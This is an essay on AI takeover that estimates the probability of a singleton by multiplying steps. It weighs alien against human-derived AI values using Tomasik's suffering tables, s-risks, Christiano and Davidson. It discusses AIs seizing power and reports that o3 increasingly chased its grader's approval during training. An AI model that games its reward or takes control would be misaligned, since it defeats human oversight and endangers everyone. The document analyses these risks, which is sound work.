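People who expect human-derived values seldom give numbers. One commenter on *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that assistants built from human writing might care about people roughly as much as people care about one another. These assistants would then align stronger AIs with their own values rather than humanity's, which might save people from extinction but leave them permanently powerless. Someone who held this view could, without contradiction, give a very low chance of extinction and a very high chance of takeover.

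The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who also rejects the book's conclusion, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. He agrees with the philosopher Will MacAskill that the risk of takeover is high but not extremely high, a range MacAskill puts at 1% to 40%. An estimate as low as 2.6% could reflect a belief that people would notice the problem in time, or that no AI would be able to take over, so it doesn't imply that an AI in control would have human values.

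### Breaking the question into steps

None of these figures is the probability that a single AI takes control and has a particular kind of values. One way to estimate that is to multiply the probabilities of each step. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance of an intelligence explosion and a 40% chance that an explosion leads to a singleton. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. The other 76% covers futures with no explosion and futures in which several powers share control.

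The first row below divides the 24% among the kinds of value, assuming a singleton has a 50% chance of alien values, a 35% chance of distorted human values and a 15% chance of endorsed human values. Each of the other rows changes one step.

| Assumptions | Explosion and singleton | Alien | Distorted | Endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 24% | 12% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Explosion 90% likely instead of 60% | 36% | 18% | 12.6% | 5.4% |
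| Singleton 10% likely instead of 40% | 6% | 3% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Alien values 20% likely instead of 50%, distorted 65% instead of 35% | 24% | 4.8% | 15.6% | 3.6% |

People can arrive at similar numbers for different reasons. Someone who agrees with Hanson that one AI is unlikely to become dominant might put the chance of an alien singleton at 3%, while someone who thinks AIs get their goals from human writing might put it at 4.8%. The first person might change their mind if one company pulled far ahead of its rivals, and the second if models began to act more to raise their scores.

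Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also mislead. Five steps with a 90% chance each give only 59% if they are independent, so anyone can make an outcome look less likely by adding steps. But if the same cause, such as a company in a hurry, drives every step, the chance of all five could be close to 90%.

The speed of an explosion probably affects both whether a singleton forms and whether its values are alien. Suppose the 60% consists of a 20% chance of a fast explosion and a 40% chance of a slower one. Suppose also that a fast explosion leads to a singleton 80% of the time, and that this singleton has alien values 60% of the time. For a slower explosion, the chance of a singleton is 20%, and the chance that it has alien values is 30%. Overall, the chance of a singleton is still 24%, and the chance of an alien one is still 12%. Now suppose that an agreement between governments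 lowers the chance of a fast explosion to 10% and raises the chance of a slower one to 50%. The chance of a singleton falls to 18% and the chance of an alien one to 7.8%, even though an explosion is as likely as before.

A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay that presents MIRI's case, would consider a takeover only a third as likely if people had three years to work with roughly human-level AI before it became superintelligent. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander estimates the length of a similar interval, from AI that could do 90% of knowledge work to AI that is smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than one year, 50% that it lasts less than four and 75% that it lasts less than ten. The chance of having at least three years is therefore between 50% and 75%. If that chance is 60% and the commenter is right, two thirds of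 the total risk of takeover comes from the 40% of cases in which people have less time.

### Related forecasters and untested forecasts

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland work together, and Alexander rewrote several drafts of their scenario. Alexander says he mostly defers to the group about timing, though he prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. Because these forecasters have influenced one another, agreement among the four is much weaker evidence than agreement among four strangers would be. Their disagreements may be more informative. Kokotajlo's probability that a wish for high scores would be prominent is ten times Larsen's, although they discussed the same arguments and worked on the same scenario.

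Nobody has a track record on this question, because no AI has taken control. Forecasters can check their predictions about AI capabilities after a few years, but someone who predicts capabilities well may still be bad at predicting what a superintelligence would want.

Experiments on present models can test some of the estimates indirectly. o3 increasingly did what it believed its grader wanted as its reinforcement learning went on. This fits Kokotajlo's 50% estimate that high scores will be prominent among Agent-3's goals better than Larsen's 5%. Suppose this result was three times as likely if high scores will be prominent as if they won't be. By Bayes' rule, Kokotajlo should then move from 50% to 75%, Lifland from 20% to 43%, and Larsen from 5% to 14%. Larsen would need several more independent results of the same strength to reach 75%.

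## Whether human-derived values would be better than alien ones

The future might not go well even if the AI in control had human-derived values. Human values, as people now act on them, allow an enormous amount of suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and factory farms mistreat many of the animals they raise. Hardly anyone wants the animals to suffer, but people want cheap meat and give the suffering little weight. An AI with the same priorities could treat far more minds this way, and *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that it could make such failings permanent.

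A universe of paperclips might contain nothing good, but it would contain nothing bad unless making the paperclips involved minds that suffer. Human-derived values could lead to a far better or far worse outcome.

### Tomasik's comparison

Tomasik, who cares most about preventing suffering, has tried to compare a rogue AI, such as a paperclip maximiser, with a "human-inspired" one. He lists ways each might cause suffering and scores each way in arbitrary units, using numbers he calls made up.

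| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers, virtual scientists and parts of the AI's own software | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that people would think crazy | −10 | – |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | – | −3.2 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | – | −15 |
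| Unknown physics that lets the AI make the universe bigger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Tomasik expects human empathy to make experiments less cruel. But many things people value require minds that keep running, whereas a paperclip is inert once an AI has made it. He imagines violent video games with conscious monsters, and a simulated party where spiders on the ceiling eat insects. Most simulations might be pleasant, but there could be so many that the unpleasant ones add up to a lot of suffering.

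The human-inspired AI scores slightly worse, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty. If the simulations people value caused 80 units of suffering instead of 100, the human-inspired AI would score slightly better, at −208.2. The rogue AI's score also depends on its goal. An AI that aimed to minimise something, such as cancer, would favour a smaller universe, and Tomasik suggests changing its −100 to about +50, which would bring its total to −60. So even someone who cares only about suffering can't conclude from these estimates that alien values are better, but they can't assume that human-derived values are better either.

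### An AI that is almost right

Tomasik thinks the risk of an AI creating people with badly flawed minds may be highest when its values are close to human ones. An AI whose goal is to create happy people could, for example, leave out details of the human brain to save computing power, and so produce vast numbers of people with severe mental illness. A paperclip maximiser has little reason to fill space with anything like a person.

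In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, he calls this a "near miss" and gives a more extreme example. Suppose an AI has a perfect description of human values and is supposed to maximise them, but an error reverses the sign, so it minimises them instead. It would then fill the galaxies with whatever people consider most terrible, and a more accurate description would make the result worse.

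Tomasik hopes this example is unrealistic, but people do make such errors. In 2016 a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff looked at a fraudulent email sent to the campaign's chairman, John Podesta. The staffer meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate" and told Podesta to change his password, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

The risk of a near miss would be almost zero if nobody tried to give AI human values, and zero if people succeeded perfectly. The risk is highest somewhere in between, so better alignment research could raise it before lowering it. Nobody knows which side of that peak current research is on.

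A near miss matters most to people who want to prevent something that is already rare. Suppose the future would normally contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposed suffering could remove at most that millionth, while one with that goal reversed would create as much suffering as is physically possible. On these figures, giving an AI a concern for suffering does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal exceeds about one in a million. Someone who wants more happiness has much less to fear from a reversal that merely removes happiness, because the future would normally contain little of the happiness that is possible. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether the conclusion is right.

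He also doubts that near misses are worse overall. An AI that made damaged people might still understand human values well enough to avoid torture, while a paperclip maximiser would have no objection to simulating people in agony if it learned something useful from them. The near-miss argument is strongest for the reversed sign, which is also the least likely example. It gives little reason to prefer paperclips to ordinary errors, such as giving one value too much weight.

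### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. An outcome can meet this definition even if most lives in it aren't bad. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a trillion of those minds were in agony, ten trillion minds would be suffering, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive.

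An AI with alien values could cause suffering through indifference. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so, so an AI might build workers that feel pain. It might also leave out joy. According to one theory, joy makes people play, which builds skills and friendships that a worker with a fixed job and all the supplies it needs might never use. How likely the AI is to cause suffering depends on what suffering requires. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI could create suffering without trying to build a mind.

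An AI with human-derived values could still let its workers suffer. If it cared only about humans, it could ignore the workers' pain. A classical utilitarian AI would count their pain, but might accept it to avoid delay. Bostrom once estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. By that estimate, spending one day redesigning the workers to feel no pain would lose about 8.6 × 10^18 potential lives.

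Some dangers exist only because the AI's values come from people. In Victorian London, some people objected that anaesthesia in childbirth might cause improper sexual dreams, and thought this mattered more than the pain. An AI that learned its values from the historical record could give such ideas too much weight. An AI could also respect human freedom so completely that it gave everyone a galaxy to rule as they liked, and a few people would probably use theirs for torture.

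Carl Shulman points out that if intense bliss and intense agony take equal energy to produce, even a slight tendency towards kindness could lead to more bliss than agony. Human-derived values probably have that tendency, since few people want suffering for its own sake, while a paperclip maximiser has none. But a future with far more happiness than suffering could still contain an astronomical amount of suffering. A classical utilitarian might accept that, but someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would not.

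Sotala and Gloor discuss ways to make failures less terrible. One is a fallback goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over if the main goal fails a safety check. Another, which Yudkowsky proposed, is never to give an AI a complete description of human values. If the sign of its goal were then reversed, the AI would lack the information to find the worst possible world. It also couldn't find the best one by itself, so this protection would require people to accept a less ambitious AI.

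### What alien values would leave out

By contrast, people who worry mainly about losing what is good favor human-derived values. Soares argues for this view in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, much as Yudkowsky did in *Value is Fragile*. Soares would be delighted by AIs that cared about all beings that can feel, however strange, and helped them get what they wanted. But he thinks most possible minds don't care about this, so fun, love, beauty and wonder would be at risk.

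He wrote a parable in response to people who find it reassuring that an AI's goals would probably be complex. In it, an AI kills everyone on Earth, then everyone in young alien civilisations around other stars. It fills the galaxies with puppet shows whose vaguely human figures never say the same thing twice. The shows are very complex, but nobody is watching them, and the AI feels nothing.

This is a good argument for preferring the values of a wide range of people to alien ones, but a weaker argument for preferring distorted human values. *Losing the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that even an AI that valued happiness might cover the galaxies with copies of one tiny mind. A hedonist would still consider that future wonderful, but someone who values only friendship and knowledge might see hardly any difference between it and one full of paperclips.

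Which future is better depends on how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness. Suppose, in addition to Tomasik's numbers, that the human-inspired future contained 1,000 units of happiness and the rogue one none. Someone who counted happiness and suffering equally would score the human-inspired future at about 772 and the rogue one at −210. Suffering would have to count about 55 times as much as happiness for the rogue future to score higher. Someone who gave no weight to happiness would prefer the rogue future however much happiness the other contained.

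Another common view is that making existing people happy matters, but creating new happy people does not. On this view, the loss of a wonderful civilisation among the stars matters little compared with what happens to the eight billion people now alive. An AI with distorted human values might then be much better than a paperclip maximiser if it spared those people, or just as bad if it killed them to make room for bliss.

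### When an AI's own goals would matter

Alien goals might also have value in themselves. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* discusses Paul Christiano's 2018 question of when an AI that doesn't try to do what people want would still be morally valuable. Christiano separates whether an AI can suffer, and so deserves kind treatment, from whether getting what it wants would make the universe good. The two are easy to confuse. For example, a conscious AI that wanted only paperclips would deserve kindness but would be a terrible ruler.

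Some people think of AIs as children and expect to be happy with whatever they choose to do. Christiano finds it just as reasonable to compare them with companies. Instead of descendants filling the universe with a strange new kind of art, people might imagine an automated PepsiCo filling it with a strange new kind of profit. He also warns that companies may design AIs to seem sympathetic, which would make it harder to tell which ones deserve sympathy.

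Still, he thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, meaning that he would rather give them control than accept a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, a good successor is worth more than 0.9. His best candidate is a civilisation that evolved in a computer simulation much as people evolved on Earth. He appeals to the golden rule, since people in that civilisation's position would want to be given a chance. For unaligned AI in general, he guessed that the value of its own flourishing might make up for 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, but said that more thought could change this figure to zero or to more than 90%. He still preferred aligned AI because it would leave people free to change their minds.

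*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that many people undervalue futures controlled by unaligned AIs because they picture a paperclip maximiser. This criticism is fair, since training on human writing may well produce an AI with richer goals. But even an AI with rich goals might create no minds that feel anything, or neglect the ones it did create.

Tomasik thinks it would be chauvinistic to assume that a mind far more capable than ours isn't conscious. He points out that such an AI would be trying to achieve what seemed to it the most important thing in the world, much as people do. He still doesn't want it to take over, because it might ignore the suffering it caused.

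If AIs do matter morally, human control risks mistreating them, which paperclip examples leave out. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that it would be extremely hard to avoid both creating dangerous AIs and mistreating AIs that merit moral consideration. A future that served human values perfectly could depend on billions of conscious AIs whose interests were ignored, and people who regard AIs as mere tools would see nothing wrong with it.

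### The charge of species loyalty

Some critics think that preferring human values is just loyalty to one's own species. Yudkowsky and Soares answer them in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a supplement to their book. The supplement cites a report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist for favouring humans over future digital life. It also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and called it arrogant to think that humans should be the final form of intelligent life.

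The charge has some force for a utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally. If AIs replaced people and lived equally good lives, the only loss would be to the people they killed or harmed. New generations always replace old ones, and on this view it doesn't matter whether the next one is human or AI. But the argument holds only if the AIs would have good lives or create beings that do, and nobody yet knows whether they would.

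Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds of every kind and want humanity to build superintelligence one day. They object to giving absolute power to a mind that would leave no room for any other. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, the idea that a tolerant society can't let the intolerant take over. Someone who loves variety might welcome a few beings that care only about titanium cubes, but can't let one of them rule the universe.

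One way to test for species loyalty is to imagine that the last humans die peacefully of old age and leave the Earth to AIs that love one another, make jokes and explore the stars. A person who finds this much worse than the same future with human descendants is loyal to the species, while a person who objects only to the paperclips and the killing is not. Many people are probably somewhere in between, and would want humans to continue but think other things matter too.

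Nobody can avoid preferring some values to others. Tomasik notes that without such preferences, we would have no reason to prefer any outcome. A utilitarian who calls other people speciesist also judges the future by a human idea, that welfare is what matters.

### A few people or an AI

The contrast between human and alien values is sharpest if the alternative to AI rule is rule by one person or a small group. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that AI rule would be less bad, though he calls his essay a rough research note.

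Davidson thinks current AIs are kinder, more patient and less selfish than most people, and that their training explains why. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty whenever they helped our ancestors reproduce, whereas developers try to reward only good behaviour. Developers can also watch an AI far more closely than a society can watch its members.

But an AI that seized power could have worse values than a human who did so, even if AIs have better values on average, because it would not be a typical AI. Suppose we score how good values are, and humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those who score below −1 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8.

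Davidson doubts this simple cut-off. Whether an AI seizes power may depend more on its respect for laws and other people's freedom than on its long-term aims. A takeover would then show that developers had failed to make the AI obedient, but would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good aims.

Humans who seize power are not typical, and some are vengeful or sadistic. An AI seems less likely to be deliberately cruel, even if its values are alien. Davidson also expects human rulers to make more catastrophic mistakes, for example in responding to threats, although they could avoid many of them by taking an AI's advice. But secure rulers with unlimited wealth would have fewer reasons to hurt anyone, so some might become kinder.

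A reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong replied that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. The answer depends largely on what one fears most. Someone who most fears human extinction has reason to prefer a human ruler, who would probably want some other people around, while someone who most fears torture has reason to prefer an AI that is indifferent to people over a ruler who enjoys hurting them.

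Davidson's case for AI relies heavily on the kindness of present models, which he acknowledges may not last. He expected future training to consist largely of automatically scored tasks, which would reward finishing the job and avoiding anything unnecessary. OpenAI's o3, which came to care more about its grader during reinforcement learning, is an example of the kind of change he worried about. If AIs came to care more about scores than about people, an AI that took over would have little of the kindness that makes Davidson prefer it to a human.
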